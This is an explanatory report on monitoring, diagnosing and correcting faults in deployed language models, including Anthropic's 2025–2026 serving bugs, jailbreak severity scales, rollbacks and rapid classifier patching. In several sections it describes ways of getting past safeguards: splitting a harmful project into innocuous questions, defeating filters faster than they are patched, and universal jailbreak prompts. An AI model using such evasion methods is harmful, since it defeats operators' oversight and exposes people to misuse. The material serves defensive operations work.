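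A good report from outside can save a lot of work. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its coding agent, was getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team had found a combination of smaller issues and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault. Fitch, an outside developer, describes a fault that the investigation missed in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. It shipped on October 1, and he reported it 99 days later with its cause, steps to reproduce it and measurements. He dates the fix to the next day. By his account, the fault gave no obvious error messages and appeared only in release builds, the versions that OpenAI ships to users, and only on some users' setups. He lists differences in the settings that Codex passed to the programs it ran.

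Outsiders can also check for changes to a model without grading its answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models). They asked for one token and the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in varying groups, so they compared averages over successive 24-hour periods. At GPT-4.1 prices, the method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint.

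The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Two providers declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach return the probabilities the method requires.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, set as low as possible. At that setting, a prompt with one clear favourite gets the same token before and after a small change to the model, but when two tokens are nearly tied, even a tiny change can switch which one the model picks. Finding prompts with near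 ties took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services tested.

Neither method is likely to find a fault that affects only a few requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a day of hourly checks has about an 18% chance of including an affected request, and one such request would hardly change the average.

Outside researchers also find gaps in safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Such reports are easier to act on than a complaint that the model "feels worse", because the operator can run the same prompts and see the result.

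### Searching the logs and watching the flag rate

Someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions might ask how a particular payroll system stores passwords, then how to make an email look as if it came from inside a company, then how to move large files without attracting attention. Analysts can find such patterns by grouping exchanges from the same account, or from accounts that share a payment card or send nearly identical prompts.

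Grouping each person's exchanges also leaves fewer false flags for people to review. If 500,000 people send 10 million exchanges a day, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate makes about 10,000 false flags when it judges single exchanges, but only about 500 when it judges each person's whole day. At ten minutes each, the 500 take about 83 hours to review, or about a day's work for ten people. But the answers have already gone out by then, and the operator can search only as far back as its logs go. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic set for Fable 5, the logs would never hold all of a project spread over three months at once.

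The filter's flag rate takes less work to monitor, because nobody has to read or grade anything. If a filter normally flags 0.05% of 10 million exchanges a day, the daily total will usually fall between about 4,860 and 5,140 if it varies only by chance, though real traffic varies more than that. A rise beyond the normal range could mean that people are attacking the system, the filter has changed, or the model has begun to answer differently.

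The operator can separate these causes with two tests. It first runs a fixed set of stored exchanges through the filter. If their scores have changed, the filter has changed. If they haven't, the operator has the model write new responses to a fixed set of prompts and scores those too. A clear change in these scores suggests that the model or its serving code has changed. If both sets score as before, the users' requests have probably changed.

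A sudden fall in flags may be more urgent than a rise, because the filter may have stopped running while requests still go through, as can happen on Azure OpenAI. A successful jailbreak is harder to spot, because the flag count doesn't include exchanges the filter misses.

### August to September 2025: three serving bugs

Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three bugs that had been active at the same time.

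The oldest bug dated from August 5, when Anthropic's routing system began mistakenly sending short Sonnet 4 requests to servers that the company was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

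About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people because each person sends many requests. Even at a constant rate of 0.8%, if each request were independent, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the requests were not independent, and "sticky" routing affected some people much more than others.

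On August 25, Anthropic introduced a second bug through a faulty setting on its TPU servers, which use AI chips designed by Google. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

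Anthropic's first public notice, which Willison quotes, covered only Opus. In it, Anthropic said the problem on Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28, and attributed it to an update to the serving software that it had since rolled back. The dates match those of the corrupted output, so Anthropic probably removed this bug from Opus 4.1 about five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

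The history of the third bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token could disappear from the list of candidates. Anthropic added a workaround.

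In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this part of the code to fix the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. The engineers did not know that the workaround had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. For some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together), this method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after this calculation, and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools on.

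Anthropic confirmed this bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on September 4. Reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so Anthropic rolled that model back on September 12. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled that model back too as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which it found had a much smaller performance penalty than before.

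### March to April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and conversation history. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in how the company's own products used the models. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

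On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

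The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once and keep all reasoning after that. Because of a bug, it kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored computations, which Anthropic believes explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

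On April 16, Anthropic tried to make Claude less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. On one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the limits in place. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

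The table gives the dates for all six faults.

| Fault | Entered | Reverted or fixed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4; on every platform by September 18 | 30; 44 for every platform |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 (effects on Opus ended August 28) | 8 (3 on Opus) |
| Wrong choice of tokens | August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both) | September 4 on Haiku 3.5; September 12 on Opus 3 | 9 or 10; 17 or 18 |
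| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

These periods don't show how hard each fault was to find. Anthropic chose the lower effort setting deliberately and spent the 34 days learning that users disliked the trade-off. It quickly identified the word limits as a fault, probably because it was already investigating complaints when it introduced the limits. The routing bug's 44 days include 14 after the first fix, while Anthropic extended the fix to every platform.

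### Why diagnosis took so long

Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy and often measured the wrong thing. Claude tends to recover from isolated mistakes, so it may pass a coding test even if a stray character broke the program on the first attempt. A user watching the same session would see the mistake and the extra minutes it took to fix.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. His criticism is reasonable for the token-selection bug, because a unit test could run the approximate and exact methods on the same list of numbers and check that they agree, without the noise of grading essays or programs. But that bug depended on the surrounding operations, so a test of this step alone might have passed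 while the full system failed.

Overlapping faults also produced contradictory evidence in 2025, because the symptoms differed between models and platforms. Misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud, so customers there had little reason to agree with a Claude Code user whose session had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with what looked like a standard load-balancing change. Overlap also makes fixes harder to judge, because if engineers remove one of three faults and the complaints continue, they may conclude that they removed the wrong thing.

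Supporting three kinds of chip multiplied the combinations that Anthropic had to check. InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility justified slower development and a worse customer experience. Using several kinds of chip gives Anthropic more capacity, and the differences between them can help with diagnosis, since a fault that appears only on TPUs must involve something particular to TPUs. But engineers can use that clue only if they know which kind of chip produced each bad response.

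Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't search freely for bad answers and trace them to their cause. Relaxing the rules would have sped up the work, but it would have reduced privacy for millions of people whose conversations had nothing to do with the bugs. Anthropic instead promised tools for investigating user feedback while preserving privacy. It also asks people to use the feedback commands in its products to give engineers the examples they need.

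In 2026, the versions of Claude Code that Anthropic's own staff used hid the deletion bug. One internal experiment changed how the system queued messages, and a separate change to how it displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by staff. After the engineers started looking for the cause, they took more than a week to find and confirm it.

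Anthropic called a long-idle session a "corner case", but such sessions were routine for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Tests that always start with a fresh session would have missed this bug however often Anthropic ran them. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

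Users can also be right that something is wrong but mistaken about the cause. Before the 2026 postmortem, a Claude Code user published a detailed analysis that discussed a setting related to Claude's reasoning. bcherny, an engineer on the Claude Code team, explained that the setting hid the reasoning from the screen without changing it.

### How many answers an operator has to grade

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, Anthropic's figure for the routing bug, and cuts the share of good answers among those requests from 80% to 40%. (These success rates are invented.) The share of good answers across all requests then falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 percentage points, from 80% to 79.68%.

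An operator can look for this drop by grading answers from before and after a change, or from a canary and the rest of the service. If the true success rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of graded answers it needs in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

The constant 7.85 comes from the standard choices of 5% significance and 80% power. With these settings, the test reports a difference 5% of the time when the groups don't differ, and detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. The formula also assumes a two-sided test, equal group sizes, independent answers, the same mix of tasks in both groups and a grader that makes no mistakes.

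For a fall from 80% to 79.68%, *n* is about 247,000, so the operator has to grade roughly 250,000 answers in each group. At one minute per answer, that is more than 8,000 hours of work. If the operator can pick out the affected requests and compare them with unaffected ones, the fall is from 80% to 40%, and about 20 answers in each group are enough. (The formula is rough for such small groups, and an exact test would need closer to 30.)

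| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Graded answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32 points | about 247,000 |
| 5% | 2 points | about 6,500 |
| 16% | 6.4 points | about 680 |
| 100%, or affected requests only | 40 points | about 20 |

The number of graded answers needed grows so fast because the formula squares the difference. If a fault affects a tenth as many requests, the operator needs about a hundred times as many graded answers to detect it. Detecting the routing bug would have taken several hundred times as many in its first three weeks as in its worst hour.

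Grading errors make detection harder. If the grader is wrong about one answer in ten, whether good or bad, the 20 answers needed become about 33 and the 247,000 become about 462,000. Detecting a small fault that affects everybody also takes many graded attempts. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found in 2026 was a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 attempts with each version of the prompt. Giving both versions the same tasks should reduce that number, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

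### What to log

Operators have to record how the system handles each request as it happens, because they usually can't reconstruct this later. Records with the right details would have distinguished the affected traffic in all six of Anthropic's cases, and would have revealed some faults without any grading.

| Fault | Details to record with each request | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to the wrong servers | Length of the input; group of servers | Short inputs on servers meant for long ones |
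| Corrupted output | Model; type of chip; version of the settings | Stray foreign characters on TPU servers after August 25 |
| Wrong choice of tokens | Model; batch size; version of the token-selection code | Bad answers at particular batch sizes |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Effort level; whether the user chose it | More complaints or failed tasks at medium effort |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | Longest idle time in the session; amount of earlier reasoning sent | Reasoning still missing several turns after a long pause |
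| Word limits in the system prompt | Version of the system prompt; model | Lower success with the new prompt |

The routing bug is the clearest example. If short inputs should never go to the long-input servers, the daily share that do should be zero. A share of 0.8% would have exposed the bug on its first day, without anyone having to judge the quality of the answers.

User reports should carry the same details. According to Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, OpenAI changed its feedback command during its Codex investigation to link each report to the hardware and group of servers involved. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users and off for others. Sixty independent flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, far too many to test.

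To help investigate misuse, the operator should also record the filter's version, its score and the action it took. If researchers then report a jailbreak, the operator can rerun their prompts, check the scores and search for similar exchanges that passed. A record of the action alone would show only that the filter had let those exchanges through.

Most of these details describe the system rather than the conversation, so engineers can search them without reading what anyone wrote. An operator can avoid using customers' conversations by sending its own test questions to every configuration. Five models on three kinds of chip, each with separate servers for short and long inputs, make 30 configurations. Testing all 30 at once makes a false alarm more likely, so each test has to be stricter, which raises the requirement from about 20 answers per configuration to about 40. Each round therefore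 needs 1,200 graded answers, plus another 1,200 from a time when the system was known to work.

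## Choosing between a filter change, a prompt change, a rollback and a withdrawal

An operator can often correct a fault before finding its exact cause. If the logs show that all the bad answers came from one group of servers, engineers can move traffic elsewhere and examine those servers later. They still need to know enough about the fault to choose a correction that will work. A filter rule against flattery would probably block a lot of sincere praise, and withdrawing a model because a server setting put Thai words into English answers would disrupt users far more than the fault did.

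### A decision procedure

The procedure below starts with the step that can't wait.

1. Judge how severe the harm is and whether it is still happening. If it is severe and nobody can undo it, restrict access to the affected subject, feature or model at once and diagnose the fault afterwards.
2. Find out which part of the system contains the fault: the weights, the instructions, the serving code or the filter.
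3. Check whether a reviewer can recognise the fault in a single exchange. If so, a classifier probably can too. If the fault shows only in averages, or in how the model treats someone over several weeks, a filter has nothing definite to stop.
4. Look for an earlier version without the fault, and test it on the examples that failed.
5. Estimate what each remaining option would cost harmless users. Choose the least disruptive one that reduces the harm enough, and decide in advance when to move to a stronger one.

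For step 2, engineers can return one part of the system at a time to its previous version and rerun the failing prompts. Four parts need four such tests, whereas trying every combination of old and new versions would take 16. If restoring the old system prompt removes the fault, the weights don't need to change. If no single reversion removes it, the parts may be interacting, or the fault may predate the recent updates, in which case a short rollback won't help.

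The spread of the fault matters most in step 5. If only one customer's product misbehaves, the operator can correct that customer's settings without affecting other customers. A fault in 0.8% of requests rarely justifies withdrawing the model for the other 99.2%, unless the harm is extreme.

| Fault | Correction to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable harmful content, such as instructions for making a poison | A new filter rule, or a lower threshold for that subject | It also stops harmless questions about the subject |
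| A line in the instructions that makes answers worse | Restore the earlier instructions | The problem that the line was meant to solve may return |
| New weights that change the model's overall manner | Roll back the weights | Users lose the new version's improvements |
| A fault in the serving code or routing | Roll back the code, or use unaffected servers | The remaining servers may not have enough capacity |
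| A classifier update that blocks harmless work | Restore the earlier classifier, or switch from refusal to fallback | Restoring it removes any protection the update added |
| A dangerous capability with unreliable safeguards | Restrict access to verified users, or withdraw the model | Many harmless users lose the model |

A prompt change can also serve as a stopgap for faults in the weights, as when OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 before rolling the model back. It takes minutes and needs no training. But the model may not follow the new instruction, and the instruction applies to every conversation, including those that were going well. A stopgap prompt will also usually get much less testing than the word limits in Claude Code's prompt, which Anthropic tested for several weeks without catching the harm they did.

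Earlier versions of a model may share a dangerous capability, and a jailbreak may get past both the filter and the instructions, so the only reliable control may be over who can use the model. Restricting access to verified users is less drastic than withdrawal, but the operator needs a verification system in place beforehand. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

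### The toolkit in "Deployment corrections"

O'Brien and colleagues set out an early version of this framework in September 2023, listing 20 tools in five groups. They focused on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people design pathogens, but most of the tools also suit lesser harms.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block known abusers; give approved users wider access |
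| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications built on the model |
| Restrictions on capabilities or features | Filter outputs; shorten the text the model can take into account; stop customers from training it further; limit how far it can act by itself |
| Restrictions on use | Ban high-stakes applications; offer only specialised versions; cut off tools such as web browsing |
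| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market; power off its servers; delete it; forbid its return until an independent review |

Developers can combine these tools. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users start running the model as an autonomous agent. Journalists discover that an opposition group has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the culprits and adding controls before raising the limit again.

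In the other case, attackers get past a company's filters faster than it can patch them, and the model starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company withdraws the model completely rather than keeping it available to approved customers, because the attackers could probably break into those customers' accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, which they adapted from guidance on computer security:

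- In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers for each correction, decides who has the authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers.
- In monitoring and analysis, staff gather data on the model's behaviour and use, look for anomalies, and pass serious cases to the people who decide.
- In execution, the developer applies the correction, activates the fallbacks, and tells customers and the relevant authorities.
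- In recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service and reviews what happened.

Some triggers can be automatic, which helps when a failure spreads too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. People still need to be able to act manually, because monitors and preset thresholds miss some failures.

Later practice has supported much of this. The paper recommended a dedicated response team, modelled on the round-the-clock security centres at many companies, and in June 2026 Anthropic announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. Anthropic also now lets some approved users use models without the output restrictions of its weapons classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted the industry to agree on a common approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published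 a brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Other parts of the framework are more dated. Output filtering is only one of the 20 tools, but operators have since developed it much further than most of the others. Rollback has no entry of its own and comes up mainly under removal from the market, where the paper suggests also withdrawing earlier versions if reverting to them might not solve the problem. This makes sense for catastrophic capabilities, but it is much less useful for flattery, bad routing and faulty prompts, which cause many of the problems in practice and which a rollback can often fix. The paper describes fallback as a backup for customers during an interruption, whereas Fable 5 can switch to another model for a single request.

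### Why developers hesitate to shut a model down

When a developer withdraws a model, products that customers have built on it may stop working, and those customers may move to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. The developer also risks losing revenue, damaging its reputation and possibly facing lawsuits. If its rivals would have kept a similar model running, its caution puts it at a competitive disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to offset these pressures.

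Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced fabricated content. Both withdrawals caused fairly little disruption because they came before many people depended on the models. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once customers had built it into many products.

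The suspension of Fable 5 doesn't settle whether they were right. It came three days after launch, as with Galactica, and followed a government order, so it is weak evidence about what a developer would choose to do with a model that customers had relied on for a year.

Developers can reduce the disruption of a shutdown in advance. O'Brien and colleagues advise them to state in their contracts that a correction may make a model slower, remove features or withdraw it entirely, and to agree with customers on a fallback for each critical use. A hospital with a tested backup can tolerate a withdrawal much better than one that had no warning.

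### Rating how severe a jailbreak is

An operator that receives dozens of jailbreak reports needs some measure of severity to decide which to deal with first. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

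Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. If it works on a single software flaw, it scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
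- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, gets zero.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have rated much higher, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find it at the time. The same output would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic's CJS-4 examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

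Adding the scores can hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each criterion, although the first produces expert-level attacks and the second may be little more than a nuisance. Anthropic therefore treats the level set by the total as a minimum. Assessors can raise it if a particular output is dangerous enough by itself, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other known problems.

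Anthropic intends a jailbreak's severity level to determine how urgently it responds. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. For less severe cases, an operator could borrow from *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, which describes responses ranging from patching the jailbreak, through identity checks and broader changes to the safeguards, to cutting off public access. A low-rated jailbreak could reasonably wait for the next scheduled filter update, while a high-rated one with no working patch would justify identity checks or withdrawal.

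### Criticism and adoption of the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used CVSS scores alone to decide what to fix first, although the scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. A US federal directive has since stopped basing repair deadlines on them. Jailbreak scores could be misused in the same way. The same technique is far more dangerous on a model that can change a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot, so an operator should adjust the published rating for the systems its own model can reach.

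CNAS proposes slightly different criteria that would capture some of this context. One of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer, through a whole conversation, or during long tasks the model carries out by itself. CNAS also wants US government agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on several companies' models. Without such tests, nobody outside the developer can easily check a claim that weaker models can do the same thing.

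Who does the rating matters as much as the criteria, since a developer has an interest in a low score. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. The article reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee any action. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body to own the scale, and suggests one with a rival scoring system that Resilient Cyber's author helped to found.

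In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic and the government assessed the same exploit report very differently. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, so the capability gain would probably have been close to zero on Anthropic's scale. The government restricted the model in response to the report. A shared scale might have narrowed the disagreement, but Anthropic wrote this one after the dispute, and its central criterion supports Anthropic's position.

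The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, with four similar criteria, each scored from zero to three. A zero means that the developer can handle the jailbreak through its usual policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

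### How much harm a quick patch prevents

Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs an hour, and a rollback will take 48 hours from the time the operator learns of the fault. With no other fix, 4,800 harmful outputs reach users in that time. If engineers deploy a filter patch after 4 hours, and it blocks 60% of the harmful outputs, 400 reach users in the first 4 hours and 40 an hour over the next 44. The total is 2,160, which is 55% fewer than with the rollback alone.

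In general, if the model produces *r* harmful outputs an hour, a patch after *a* hours removes a share *s* of them, and the rollback is complete after *T* hours, the total is

*r* × [*T* − *s*(*T* − *a*)].

Changing the numbers gives very different results.

| What happens | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| No patch; rollback at 48 hours | 4,800 |
| Patch at 4 hours removes 60%; rollback at 48 hours | 2,160 |
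| The same patch arrives at 24 hours | 3,360 |
| Patch at 4 hours removes 95% | 620 |
| Patch at 4 hours removes 60%, but attackers get around it 12 hours later | 4,080 |
| Patch at 4 hours removes 60%, but the rollback slips to 120 hours | 5,040 |
| Withdrawal at 4 hours, with no patch | 400 |

The patch helps if the rollback stays on schedule, but it does harm if it makes the fault seem less urgent and the rollback slips. With the 60% patch, the total passes 4,800 after 114 hours, so a delay of just under three days cancels the benefit. A patch also helps less when the rollback is quick. If the rollback takes only 6 hours, the patch reduces the total from 600 to 480, and the engineers might do better to work on the rollback instead.

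If there is no good earlier version to roll back to, the patched model keeps producing 960 harmful outputs a day, or 28,800 in 30 days, and the patch only postpones a decision about withdrawal. To avoid postponing it indefinitely, the operator can set a maximum acceptable rate of remaining harm and a deadline for a permanent fix when it deploys the patch. If the harm exceeds that rate or the fix misses the deadline, the operator withdraws the model or restricts access.

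Whether withdrawal is worth it depends on how much harmless use it would end. Suppose the service handles 10 million exchanges a day and the patch wrongly stops 0.1% of the harmless ones. The patch prevents 1,440 harmful outputs a day and stops about 10,000 harmless exchanges, or about 7 for each harmful output prevented. Withdrawing the model as well would prevent the remaining 960 harmful outputs but end almost 10 million more harmless exchanges, or about 10,400 for each additional harmful output prevented. Withdrawal makes sense only if one harmful output does more damage than losing about 10,400 harmless answers. That is clearly true of working instructions for a mass poisoning, but not of an overly flattering answer. The 10,400 figure overstates the loss if users can easily switch to another model.

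These totals start when the operator learns of the fault. If that took five days, the model had already produced 12,000 harmful outputs, far more than any choice of correction in the table could prevent.

### Patching a classifier from a few examples

A patch for a new jailbreak has to stop variations as well as the reported prompts. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) studied how to do this from very few examples. The methods it tested start with "proliferation", in which a language model writes many new attacks similar to the one observed. The most effective method then fine-tuned an input classifier on these attacks. After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, it reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15.

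The second figure is the better guide to an incident, because attackers change their prompts once the old ones fail. In the worked example, a 15-fold reduction after 4 hours would cut harmful outputs to about 7 an hour, for a total of about 690 by the time of the rollback. But this assumes that the operator can train, test and deploy the classifier within 4 hours, and that the attackers don't find a completely new strategy. Anthropic announced its new Fable 5 classifier 18 days after suspending the model.

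The speed of patching also affects whether a developer can argue that a model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. In this one, a hypothetical developer pays people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer uses this estimate to model how many would-be attackers the effort would deter, and keeps updating the result after release so it can respond if the risk rises.

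Faster patching increases the effort an attacker needs. Suppose a harmful project needs 30 days of access to a jailbroken model, and each new jailbreak takes 30 hours of work to find. If the operator patches each jailbreak after 18 days, the attacker needs two, or 60 hours. If the operator takes one day, the attacker needs 30 jailbreaks, or 900 hours, and many people would give up.

A skilled team would need less time. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. At that rate, 30 jailbreaks would take 180 hours, which a determined group could manage. The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every jailbreak within a day. Anthropic looks for them with offline classifiers more powerful than its real-time ones. An attacker whose jailbreak evades both needs only that one, however fast the operator can patch.

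## Rolling a model back to an earlier version

A rollback takes a faulty model out of use instead of leaving it running behind a patched classifier. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, sums up the policy of Google's reliability engineers as "rollbacks are normal". A team that finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release rolls it back before investigating, and nobody treats the rollback as an attack on the people who wrote the code.

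The alternative is to roll forward, which means re-releasing the new version with a quick fix. Hilton advises against this for faults that users can see. Engineers make mistakes when they write a fix while their managers wait for it, and at Google such fixes have often failed to solve the problem or made it worse. The case against rolling forward is probably stronger for a language model's weights. A fix to ordinary code may be one line, but correcting a behavior that a model learned in training usually takes more training, and the operator then has to test the whole model again.

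### The procedure

Most of the work comes before the release, because an operator can only roll back to a version it has kept.

1. Before releasing a new version, decide what would trigger a rollback and who can order it. Store the current version's weights, instructions, settings and filters together, ready to run.
2. Reserve enough servers to bring the earlier version back at full traffic.
3. When a fault appears, halt any release still in progress and load the earlier version on spare servers. Rerun the prompts that exposed the fault, to check that this version really lacks it.
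4. Move traffic across in steps. After each one, compare the two versions' error rates, delays, flag rates and graded answers, since the rollback can introduce faults of its own.
5. Confirm which version is answering on every platform, in every region and in every product. One of Anthropic's fixes in 2025 needed another 14 days to reach every platform.
6. Tell users what changed and when, so that they can recheck work they did with the faulty version.

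The second step can be expensive. Google describes blue/green deployment, in which an operator runs two complete copies of a system, one serving users and one standing by. To roll back, the operator only has to redirect traffic to the standby copy, but the system needs twice the resources. Few operators of large language models are likely to leave half their chips idle, so they have to reuse the servers running the faulty version.

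Suppose a service needs 900 servers and has 100 spare. Engineers load the earlier version onto the spare servers and move a ninth of the traffic there. They then load the earlier version onto the 100 servers this frees, and repeat until all the traffic has moved. If each round takes 30 minutes, including checks, the nine rounds take 4.5 hours. The rollback would take 1.5 hours with 300 spare servers and 22.5 hours with only 20. In general, a rollback takes about *LN*/*S* hours, where *L* is the hours per round, *N* is the number of servers the service needs, and *S* is the number of spare servers.

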